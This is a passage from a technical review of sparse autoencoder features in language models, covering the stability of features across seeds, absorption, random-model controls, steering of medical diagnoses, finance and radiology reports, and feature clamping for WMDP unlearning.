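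Peng and colleagues attribute the features' poor performance to information that a dictionary drops. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a classifier only a little, so their result doesn't prove that the features are wrong. It does mean that a probe is the better starting point for someone who has labelled notes and wants to detect heart failure.

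### Finding patterns that nobody specified

The best reply to this evidence is that features are the wrong tool for detecting known concepts. Peng and colleagues distinguish acting on a known concept from discovering an unknown one. A hospital that wants to know which notes mention heart failure can label some notes and train a probe. But if it wants to find what in the notes predicts readmission, it can't train a probe for a factor nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary offers thousands of candidate features, and the hospital can test each one against readmission. Peng and colleagues cite studies that successfully used this approach to find what predicts clicks on news headlines and how the parties differ in speeches to Congress.

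Kantamneni and colleagues made two small discoveries about datasets by examining features. One feature, which separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, was active mainly on full stops, and this led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in one. They used another feature, apparently for ungrammatical text, to find sentences that a well-known dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical. They later showed that they could also find both problems with logistic regression, for example by running the classifier on other text and looking at where it scored highest. Features were still more convenient, because public descriptions of them already exist and because several features can separate patterns that one classifier merges into a single score.

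Features can be useful for generating hypotheses, which then need confirmation. Suppose a feature described as "social isolation" predicts readmission. The hospital should have people label new notes for social isolation and check whether their labels predict readmission, because the feature's description may be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, the best feature for a task about Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

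### Would a second dictionary contain the same features?

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary to a feature in the other so that total similarity was as high as possible. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

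By this rule, 42% of the features in a 32,768-feature dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M recurred, as did 30% of those in a 131,072-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Wider dictionaries overlapped less, and TopK dictionaries overlapped less than ReLU ones.

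A feature can have a good description and still not reappear when the dictionary is trained with another seed. One Pythia feature marked the abbreviated country name in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The closest match under another seed responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to show the contrast, so it isn't typical, but a researcher with only the first dictionary couldn't have known that the feature depended on the seed.

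A feature number is an index into one dictionary file. "Feature 15378", the public-information feature in the trade-secret study, identifies a feature only when given with the model, layer, dictionary release, width and L0. With those details, anyone can download the file and check the result. But one dictionary can't establish that *Gemma-2 2B* itself has a feature for public information. Agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries is weaker support than it looks, because Google's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for all of them. Resampling the passages, as Zhang and Ashley did, doesn't help either, because it leaves the dictionary unchanged.

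Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Comparing only decoder directions and using smaller dictionaries should both raise this figure. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing a set of stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to balance how often each kind is active.

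Even the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently, just as positions on a map can be described using north and east or north-east and north-west. A direction built from group averages is therefore safer to cite than a single feature, because any accurate dictionary should roughly reproduce it.

This is less reassuring for specialist vocabulary. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned a substring, compared with 11%. A feature for part of a drug's name fits that profile, and a pharmacist may need it even if it contributes almost nothing to average prediction.

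The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With a variant of TopK, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's. With ReLU, the share rose from 28% to 47%. O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical dictionaries on about 50 million tokens, so accurate reconstruction is little evidence that a particular feature, such as the one for femur fractures, would appear again.

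Ghosh and colleagues also show why a match needs a minimum similarity. One feature from the smaller training run responded to medical topics, particularly cancer and research. Both the encoder and decoder weights matched it to a feature in the reference dictionary that responded to mathematical expressions, code and formatting. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

### When an "infection" feature misses an infection

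Feature splitting does little harm if a researcher can find the separate features, such as one for words starting with a capital L and one for words starting with a small l, and combine them. *Absorption* is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope feature that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but is inactive on "short". A separate feature for "short" is active instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part of the direction, the "short" feature no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

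The training loss encourages a general feature to stay inactive on some of the specific cases it should cover. As an invented medical example, suppose the model represents infection by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the infection is pneumonia, so the activation for "pneumonia" is (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct this activation. If the pneumonia feature instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good with one fewer active feature, so training favours an infection feature that is inactive on pneumonia.

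Suppose that 200 of 1,000 short passages are about an infection, and 80 of those are about pneumonia. The infection feature is active on 90% of the 120 passages about other infections, none of the 80 about pneumonia, and 2% of the 800 unrelated passages.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Infections found | 180 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| Recall | 90% | 54% |
| Precision | 92% | 87% |
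| AUC, counting the feature as on or off | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Precision hardly changes, so reading the feature's strongest examples would not reveal the problem. Recall also depends on which infections the patients have, and would be 18% on a ward where 160 of the 200 infections were pneumonia. Adding the pneumonia feature would fix the detector, but only a researcher who had measured recall separately for each named infection would know to add it.

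Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in wide dictionaries and in those with a low L0. This is a problem for specialist fields, because a dictionary has to be wide to have separate features for rare diseases. Ghosh and colleagues report that more training text doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Nested dictionaries such as Gemma Scope 2 are one attempt to reduce it. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only for spelling, where the right answer is known for every token, so its extent in medicine or law is unknown. A linear probe can still recover the absorbed information, and so can a group of features that includes the narrow ones.

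### Inserting words and rewriting texts

Features can also look more abstract than they are. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. The L1 penalty in effect subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets any strength below that amount to zero. Suppose the amount is 0.2. A stock word that always adds a length of 1 in the same direction keeps a strength of 0.8. If the meaning of the passage also has a length of 1 but is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, each part is only 0.1 and is set to zero, so the dictionary keeps only the word. This is a simplified model of a trained dictionary, so Ma and colleagues treat it as motivation for experiments.

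They selected the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text in each of several models and layers. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They measured the change as

$$d = \frac{\text{average strength after insertion} - \text{average strength before}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the features responded with a *d* of at least 0.2, a small effect. In the main configurations, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect, with a *d* of at least 0.8. These shares are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest result.

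They then tested 248 of the features that had not responded. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected and wrote texts meant to disprove it. Some texts contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature to at least half its maximum. Others restated real reasoning in new words and were meant to push activation below 5% of the maximum. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

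The standard is very strict. A feature that was right on 95% of texts could fail, because the language model searches for the other 5%. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features. Reasoning is an unusually hard target because it has no subject matter of its own, whereas words like "oedema" are evidence that a passage is about medicine.

The same tests work on a supposed heart-failure feature if the researcher first decides what it should respond to. One set of texts would be recipes with cardiac terms inserted. The other would be notes about heart failure rewritten as a letter to the patient's family, with no technical terms. The expected results are:

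| What the feature responds to | Recipes with cardiac terms | Notes rewritten as letters |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac vocabulary | active | inactive |
| Heart failure | inactive | active |
| Layout of hospital notes | inactive | inactive |

If inserting "furosemide", "oedema" and "ejection" into recipes raises the feature's average strength from 0.1 to 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then *d* is 1.2. If dermatology terms give a *d* of 1.0, the feature responds to medical words in general. Doctolib's "laboratory" feature, which did not activate on a passage about blood tests, would fail the rewriting test.

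### Dictionaries of models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of these features scored about as well on fuzzing as descriptions of features from the trained model. The gap was wider in small models.

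A model with random weights has learned no medicine, but it still gives the token "pneumonia" the same starting vector every time, so a sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for it. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, the interpretability scores fell almost to chance. An accurate feature description such as "mentions of pneumonia" is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about pneumonia. Trained and random models did differ on one measure, the variety of tokens that activate a feature, which increased in later layers of trained models but stayed at one or a few tokens in random ones.

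In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted how the dictionary could train. In some versions they fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, and in another they let the decoder directions move only a little from a random start. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.69 on detecting a given concept with a single feature, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained dictionaries. However, the version with limited movement still leaves room for learning, because its encoder trains freely and a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6.

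Their test on artificial data is stronger evidence because the true features were known. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, most of them rare. Three of the four dictionary designs, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most frequent features, which suggests they could miss features for rare diseases. Real activations may have more structure than random directions do, which could make their features easier to recover.

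These results show that a study needs its own random-model control, not that any particular medical feature is meaningless. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, could repeat their search on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. If the best "circulatory" feature there also had an AUC near 0.88, the vocabulary of the hospital notes would be enough to explain the result.

### Minimum checks for a claim about a domain feature

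The checks depend on how much the researcher claims. Each claim in the table also needs the checks in the rows above it.

| Claim | Minimum checks |
|---|---|
| The feature flags passages about heart failure | Unseen patients; similar diseases as negatives; precision, and recall for each subtype; a probe and a word-count classifier given the same text |
| It responds to more than vocabulary | Inserted terms; plain-language rewrites; the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the model |
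| The model, and not just this dictionary, has such a feature | A dictionary trained from another seed, containing a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 that is active on the same passages |
| The model uses the feature | Switching it off changes the model's answers more than switching off a comparable feature |

The word-count classifier is the easiest of these checks to run and can be decisive, as its near-perfect score on the legal passages showed. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) offers a template for the last row. Liu and Deng switched off features tied to particular output words and compared each with another feature from the same layer, matched for size and active at the same position. In 88 to 100% of pairs, switching off the word-linked feature changed that word's score more than switching off the matched feature did. A test of a heart-failure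 feature should measure the diagnosis or the advice instead of a word's score, since a model can stop writing "cardiac" and still recommend the same treatment.

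## Does amplifying a field's features improve answers in that field?

A feature can be active on every note about heart failure and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers strengthen the feature, or a direction built from many features, while the model runs. In medicine and finance, this has moved answers in the intended direction and sometimes made them more accurate. But most of the gains are small, and in several experiments the researchers had to know the right answer before they could choose what to strengthen.

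### Adding a direction to an activation

The simplest form of steering, as described in *Qwen-Scope*, replaces a token's activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive strength adds more of the property and a negative one removes some. The model then continues from $h'$ with its weights unchanged. The direction can belong to one feature, combine several, or be a difference of means. (Clamping instead forces a feature to a fixed strength, whatever its strength was before.)

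The choice of layer matters because later layers have to turn the added direction into a different answer. Few layers remain to do this if the direction is added very late in the network, and later layers may overwrite the change if it is added very early. Researchers can add the direction at a single token, such as the last one before a multiple-choice answer, or at every token the model writes. Steering every token usually has more effect, but mistakes can build up because each altered word becomes input for the next.

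Adding a feature's direction at too high a strength overwhelms the rest of the activation. In the toy example from the first section, the token "failure" had the activation (3.0, 5.0, 2.1), which has a length of 6.2. Adding the heart-failure direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) at a strength of 2 gives (3.0, 6.2, 3.7), which keeps most of the original content. A strength of 50 gives (3.0, 35.0, 42.1), which has a length of 54.8. Transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the original content would shrink to about a ninth of its former size. The later layers would then receive almost the same vector for every word, and the text would tend to become repetitive or incoherent.

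### Injecting the direction of the correct chapter

Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave eleven models hospital discharge summaries, each with a list of the seventeen diagnostic chapters, lettered A to Q, and asked for the letter of the main diagnosis. At the last token of the prompt, they added the direction for the note's true chapter, which they had built from average feature strengths. They tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 100, positive and negative. They chose the best layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the change in the correct letter's probability on the other half.

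| Model | Layer | Strength | Probability before | Change | Change beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 30 | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19 | 10 | 0.465 | +0.052 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32 | 3 | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 30 | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 100 | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B, base | 8 | 100 | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
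| Gemma-3-4B, assistant | 8 | 100 | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B | 6 | 100 | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B, base | 5 | 100 | 0.321 | +0.002 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B, assistant | 2 | 100 | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B | 11 | 100 | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

The probability rose by 0.04 to 0.08 on the Qwen models and by at most about 0.02 on the Gemma models. For the two Gemma-3-27B models, the confidence intervals include zero. Negative strengths lowered the probability, as expected if the model uses the direction.

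The task is closer to classifying a diagnosis than to making one, because the summaries still contained the discharge diagnosis. The list of options also had the same shifted code ranges as the paper's table of chapters, which may have confused the models. If so, some of the errors that the injection corrected could have come from the prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used four controls. In the first, they injected *random directions* at the same strength. The last column of the table shows the change minus the average effect of these random directions. It can be larger than the change itself because random directions often did harm. On the base version of Gemma-3-4B, they lowered the probability by 0.035, which accounts for most of the 0.041 in the last column. On MedGemma-4B, random directions helped slightly more than the chapter direction did. The researchers suspect this is because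 the dictionary came from the model's non-medical parent.

The *output-word* control tests whether the chapter direction raises the right letter's score without involving any medical content. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a stored direction for that token, so a chapter direction that resembled the letter's stored direction could have this effect. On Qwen3-8B, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, and injecting the letter's direction did not reproduce the effect. The chapter direction could still work by promoting words such as "cardiac", which the model then matches to "Circulatory System" in the list. Injecting the stored directions for such words would test this.

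The other two controls injected the shuffled-label directions described earlier and the wrong chapter's direction. The paper gives no effect sizes for either on this task. The wrong-chapter test would be especially useful if it also measured the effect on the wrong chapter's letter. If adding the respiratory direction to a cardiology note makes the model answer "respiratory", the direction controls the answer whether or not the answer is right.

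### Why the best layer to read is not the best layer to change

The features separated the chapters about equally well at every depth, but on the Qwen models steering worked best roughly 60 to 85% of the way through the network. On Qwen3-8B, moving from the weakest to the strongest injection changed the correct letter's probability by 0.283 at the most responsive layers, but by only 0.022 around the layer where the chapters were easiest to separate.

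A property can be read wherever the information is present, but changing the answer requires later layers to use the information from that place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the gap this way, since a note's vocabulary is present from the first layer onwards but the model selects an answer letter much later. However, their comparison also mixes depth with position, because they read the chapters from an average over all the tokens of a note but injected the direction only at the last token of the prompt.

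How well a direction steers can depend heavily on where in a text it is taken from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, built directions for general behaviours, such as mentioning cats or using emoji. Steering succeeded in 48% of cases on average when they took the activation at the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, compared with 20% when they averaged over answers that already showed it. They conclude that the best source is the point just before the model acts. The chapter directions were averaged over finished notes, which resembles the weaker method, so directions taken just before the model names a diagnosis might steer better.

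The Gemma models don't fit the same account of depth, because their best layers were all in the first quarter of the network. Their injections may also have been too weak. On all six, the best strength was 100, the largest tested. At the layer that Vaidyanathan and colleagues later steered in the assistant version of Gemma-3-4B, the typical difference between a chapter's average activation and the average of the other notes had a length of 667, compared with 18 for Qwen3-8B. A strength of 100 is therefore 15% of that length for Gemma-3-4B and more than five times it for Qwen3-8B. On the six Gemma models and II-Medical-8B, the effect at the chosen layer did not fall within the tested range, although the paper describes it as rising and then falling with strength on every model.

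### Diagnoses in free text

For free text, Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore set the strength relative to each model's typical difference between chapters. They added the true chapter's direction at every token while three models wrote a diagnosis for each of 1,624 unseen notes, then scored whether the text named the correct chapter.

| Model | Net gain per 100 notes | p-value | Became correct | Became wrong |
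|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 0.047 | 46 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.3 | 0.001 | 87 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-4B, assistant | 1.2 | 0.080 | 69 | 49 |

The last two columns are calculated from the net gain and the number of answers that changed, assuming that the paper counted only changes between right and wrong. This assumption fits the reported p-values. If so, the injection made more than one right answer wrong for every two it corrected, even though it always pointed towards the right chapter. Random directions didn't help, and directions for the wrong chapter made the answers worse. That ordering held on all three models and is the study's best evidence that the content of the direction matters.

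### When nobody knows the right chapter

In both experiments, the researchers looked up the correct chapter and injected its direction. This is a sound way to test whether a model uses a direction, but it is much like telling the model the answer. The slight improvement that follows is therefore little evidence that the method would help with diagnosis when nobody knows the answer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues reply that a hospital usually knows which department a system serves. A cardiology ward could strengthen the circulatory direction for every patient. Whether this helps depends on how often the diagnosis matches the department. Suppose the right direction adds 2 correct diagnoses per 100 notes and a wrong one removes 3. The ward then gets more correct diagnoses overall only if more than 60% of its patients have a circulatory diagnosis. If 90% do, always answering "circulatory" would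 already be right 90% of the time, and the patients who most need a careful diagnosis are the other 10%. A realistic test would strengthen the direction for the department that admitted each patient and count patients whose diagnosis falls outside that department's field separately.

The hospital could instead tell the model which department it is working in. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues assigned ten models the role of a specialist in the note's true field, accuracy on the seventeen-way task rose by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on the base version of Gemma-3-27B, where injection had raised the correct letter's probability by less than 0.2 points. Accuracy and probability are different measures, but that hardly explains so wide a gap. Naming the wrong specialty did little harm, lowering accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the Qwen models and about two on the Gemma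 assistant models.

The benefit of a role may not extend to longer answers. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared Qwen3.5-27B's answers to questions about muscles, bones and joints. When they had a preference, they chose the answer written without a role 41 times and the one written as a matching specialist 23 times. According to the paper, the role made the answers more focused on diagnosis but led the model to claim authority it did not have. The study does not compare prompting and injection on the same free-text task.

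### Risk aversion, interest rates and share prices

In their study of economic concepts, Chen and colleagues also argue that features can adjust a model's behavior gradually in a way that prompts can't. They asked the model to choose between a safe and a risky investment. The probability of the risky choice changed smoothly as they strengthened a feature for risk aversion, but it changed in jumps when they instructed the model to be "1%", "2%" or "3%" more risk-averse.

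They then offered two projects with the same risk, one of which was worth more, so risk aversion should make no difference. The steered model chose the better project at every strength they tried, whereas the prompted model switched to the worse one once the instruction became strong enough. This is a good test of side effects, but an intervention too weak to change anything would also pass it. A fair comparison would use a prompt and a steering strength that shift the choice between safe and risky investments by the same amount.

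Chen and colleagues also found that the prompt changed many features unrelated to risk aversion, far more than steering did. This is partly because an instruction adds words, which activate features of their own, while steering starts by changing a single feature.

They also used steering to correct errors. As described earlier, the model wrongly predicted that Treasury bill rates would rise during the 2008 crisis. Strengthening a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to lower interest rates, made the model predict a fall and mention the central bank in its explanation. But the researchers knew that rates had fallen and chose a feature that fitted that outcome, so this resembles injecting the correct chapter. Applying the same setting to years when rates rose would show whether it improves forecasts or only lowers them.

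The experiment on share prices has a more independent measure of success. The model classified news about companies as good or bad, and its answers were too optimistic. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment made it call fewer items good, and share prices rose more after the ones it still called good. The Sharpe ratio of a simulated portfolio based on the answers rose 6%, from 4.24 to 4.51. Prompting the model to be "less optimistic" lowered the ratio well below 4.24.

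### Chest X-ray reports with fewer omissions and more false findings

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, tested steering in radiology without anyone having to supply the correct answer for each patient. They steered three models that write reports from chest X-rays, changing only the part that generates text. They first looked for features whose average strength differed between reports with many errors and reports with few, and kept about 500 at each of four layers. They then switched off each feature in turn while the model wrote reports on 100 validation images. If errors fell, the feature went on a list to suppress, and if errors rose, it went on a list to boost.

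When the model writes a new report, suppressed features go to zero and boosted ones double. The method adds only the resulting difference to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\left(\text{decode}(z') - \text{decode}(z)\right)$$

Here $z$ holds the original feature strengths and $z'$ the edited ones. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the dictionary's error. An earlier version, which blended in the edited reconstruction, made the reports much worse at strengths of 0.25 and above. Unlike adding a fixed direction, doubling a feature does nothing where the feature is inactive. In the toy dictionary, doubling a heart-failure feature on a token where its strength is 2.0, with $\alpha$ = 0.2, would add 0.4 times its direction.

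The researchers chose the settings using validation data, then tested them on 3,314 images. The main measure, GREEN, uses a language model to compare each report with the radiologist's. The score is the number of matching findings divided by the number of matching findings plus significant errors. The score rose from 27.7% to 28.8% on RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% on LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% on CheXOne.

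On RadVLM, however, the total number of errors also rose:

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| All significant errors | 15,379 | 16,014 |

A report with 3 matching findings, 2 missing and 2 false scores 3/7, or 43%. If steering recovers one missing finding but adds two false ones, the score rises to 4/9, or 44%, although the report now has five errors instead of four. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and describe the result as more complete reporting. Whether it is an improvement depends on the use, since a missed tumour can be fatal, while a false one may lead to an unnecessary scan. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. On a second collection of X-rays, the same settings reduced RadVLM's total errors by 713.

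The largest reported gain is probably too high. The paper reports a relative rise of 17.0% for CheXOne in a weighted average of four measures. But none of the four rose by more than 11.7%, so their average can't have risen by 17%. Using the paper's weights, the rise is about 10%.

CheXOne's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning, so steering can improve a model even after such training, but it doesn't replace the training. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe their gains as moderate compared with those from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and recommend the method mainly for inspecting a model. Its practical advantage is that it needs less computing. Reinforcement learning for a version of RadVLM took about 350 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

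### Prompts and simpler directions as competitors

In the broadest comparison of steering methods, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), prompting did best, fine-tuning came second, and features from Gemma Scope did worse than a simple difference of means. *AxBench* tested whether each method could make the assistant versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions, using 500 concepts at each of four model layers. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets 0.

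AxBench measures whether a model mentions a subject, not whether what it says is correct, so a model could get full marks for mentioning heart failure in a recipe. The GPT-2 experiment by Joshi and colleagues, in which amplifying legal features produced more legal vocabulary, has the same limit. AxBench also took its concepts from generated feature descriptions, so a feature with a wrong description would fail even if it steered the model well towards a different concept.

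In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) repeated the test with better-chosen features. They used posts from question-and-answer forums on law, biology, chemistry, physics and other subjects, where users had tagged each post by topic. They matched features to tags, discarded features that had little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the strength of each feature separately. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting.

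AxBench sampled its concepts at random, so their result shows only that some features steer well, not that a typical one does. Their method also relies on tagged posts, which gives up one of the main advantages of a sparse autoencoder, that it needs no labels. The fair comparison is with a difference-of-means direction computed from the same posts.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues made that kind of comparison on three Qwen-family models, using the same notes, layers and strengths for both directions. The feature-built direction did better on all three. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the probability of the correct letter by up to 0.038, while the raw difference of means raised it by no more than 0.003. On II-Medical-8B, the largest gains were 0.073 with the feature-built direction and 0.049 with the raw one. On Qwen3-30B, at a strength of 10, the feature-built direction raised the probability by 0.009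 and the raw one lowered it by 0.029.

The size of the gap is puzzling because, if the first direction uses all the features, the two directions differ only by what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the dictionary drops components that later layers don't use. The gap could also be an artefact of averaging. According to *Qwen-Scope*, some activations in Qwen3-8B are extremely large, especially at the first token of a text, and the Qwen Team left these out when it trained the dictionaries. If the clinical averages included the first token, it would have had more weight in short notes than in long ones. The raw direction would then partly reflect the length of a note, and the dictionary might remove some of that effect. Recomputing the raw direction without the first token would show whether this explains the gap.

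Directions built from features have also done well on general tasks. In Liu and colleagues' study, all four ways of selecting features beat the raw difference of means on five of six combinations of model and task, and all four did worse than it on the sixth. On Llama-2 7B, 66% of outputs showed the intended sentiment with the best selection method, compared with 45% with the raw difference of means.

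None of these general tasks measures accuracy, which is harder to improve. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering without sparse autoencoders on coding, social reasoning, arithmetic, logic and a letter-counting game. A single difference-of-means direction lowered accuracy in 10 of 15 combinations of model and task, and putting one worked example in the prompt lowered it in 11. A mixture of five directions, with weights tuned on a few examples of the task, raised accuracy in all 15. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mixture raised the coding score from 59% to 72%, although the five directions represented personality traits unrelated to coding, such as extraversion and conscientiousness.

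## Can a field's knowledge be suppressed through its features?

Researchers can also use steering to make a model's answers worse. Those concerned about misuse want a model that fails questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks but answers everything else as well as before, an aim they call *unlearning*. They have brought small models' scores on such questions close to chance by forcing a few features to negative values. But most of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged, and few of the tests cover the ordinary biology and computer security closest to the hazardous topics.

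### The WMDP benchmark

Most of this work uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. According to *ICCU* (2026), the version now in use has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because publishing questions that test it directly would help attackers. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, resembles it or forms part of it, and removed any that seemed too sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. The two models they tried scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the proxy works. A model with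 a high score still may not be able to combine the facts into a workable plan.

The benchmark comes with *forget texts*, which represent what the model should lose, and *retain texts*, which represent what it should keep. The forget texts are passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and biology papers related to the benchmark's questions. The retain texts cover general biology and ordinary programming. Li, Pan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as retain texts instead, because their method worked better when the two collections were clearly different, and many studies do the same. The drawback is that nothing in the training then protects the model's knowledge of ordinary microbiology.

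To measure side effects, most studies use MMLU, a general test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

### What clamping does to an activation

When researchers clamp a set $S$ of features to a chosen value $c$, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \sum_{j \in S,\; f_j > 0} (c - f_j)\, d_j$$

where $f_j$ is a feature's strength on the token and $d_j$ is its direction. Tokens on which no selected feature is active stay the same.

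If a feature has a strength of 4 and $c$ is −20, the activation moves by −24 times the feature's direction. For the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) from the toy dictionary, that is a shift of (0, −14.4, −19.2). Setting the feature to zero would shift the activation by only (0, −2.4, −3.2).

Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution and leaves it at the lowest value it can have on real text, because the encoder never produces a negative strength. Clamping it to −20 may push the model's activation to values that rarely or never occur in normal use, so a wrong answer could come from disruption rather than missing information.

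### Clamping one feature for evolution

Farrell and colleagues first tested clamping in 2024 on gemma-2b-it, the assistant version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, using a dictionary they had trained for layer 9 of 18. They clamped feature 9163, the feature for natural selection and adaptation described earlier. It is active mainly on the correct option of a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

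With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct option a probability above 0.99, and this changed little down to a value of −5. The probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. The model's predictions of web text barely got worse over this range, and its accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not fall even at −30.

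Zeroing may have failed because other features, or the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, carried the same information. The confident wrong answer at −20 doesn't look like forgetting either, because a model that had lost the knowledge would guess. It should then be right in about 6 of the 24 possible orders of the four options. In this example, the clamp made the model wrong in 19 of the 24. For other combinations of feature and question, the number wrong ranged from 2 to 24.

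### Many features, compared with fine-tuning

The usual rival is *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights. Its loss has the form

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h(x_{forget}) - u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_{retain}) - h_0(x_{retain}) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the fine-tuned model, $h_0$ is the activation in the original model and $u$ is a scaled random vector. The first term scrambles activations on forget texts, and the second keeps activations on retain texts close to the original ones. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

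Farrell and colleagues compared RMU with clamping 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3 of the assistant version of Gemma-2 2B, using a Gemma Scope dictionary. Clamping lowered the biology score about as much as RMU did, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects more. It harmed the model's prediction of web text less than RMU did, especially with only 10 features. They concluded that either the dictionaries or the intervention would have to improve greatly before features could compete with fine-tuning.

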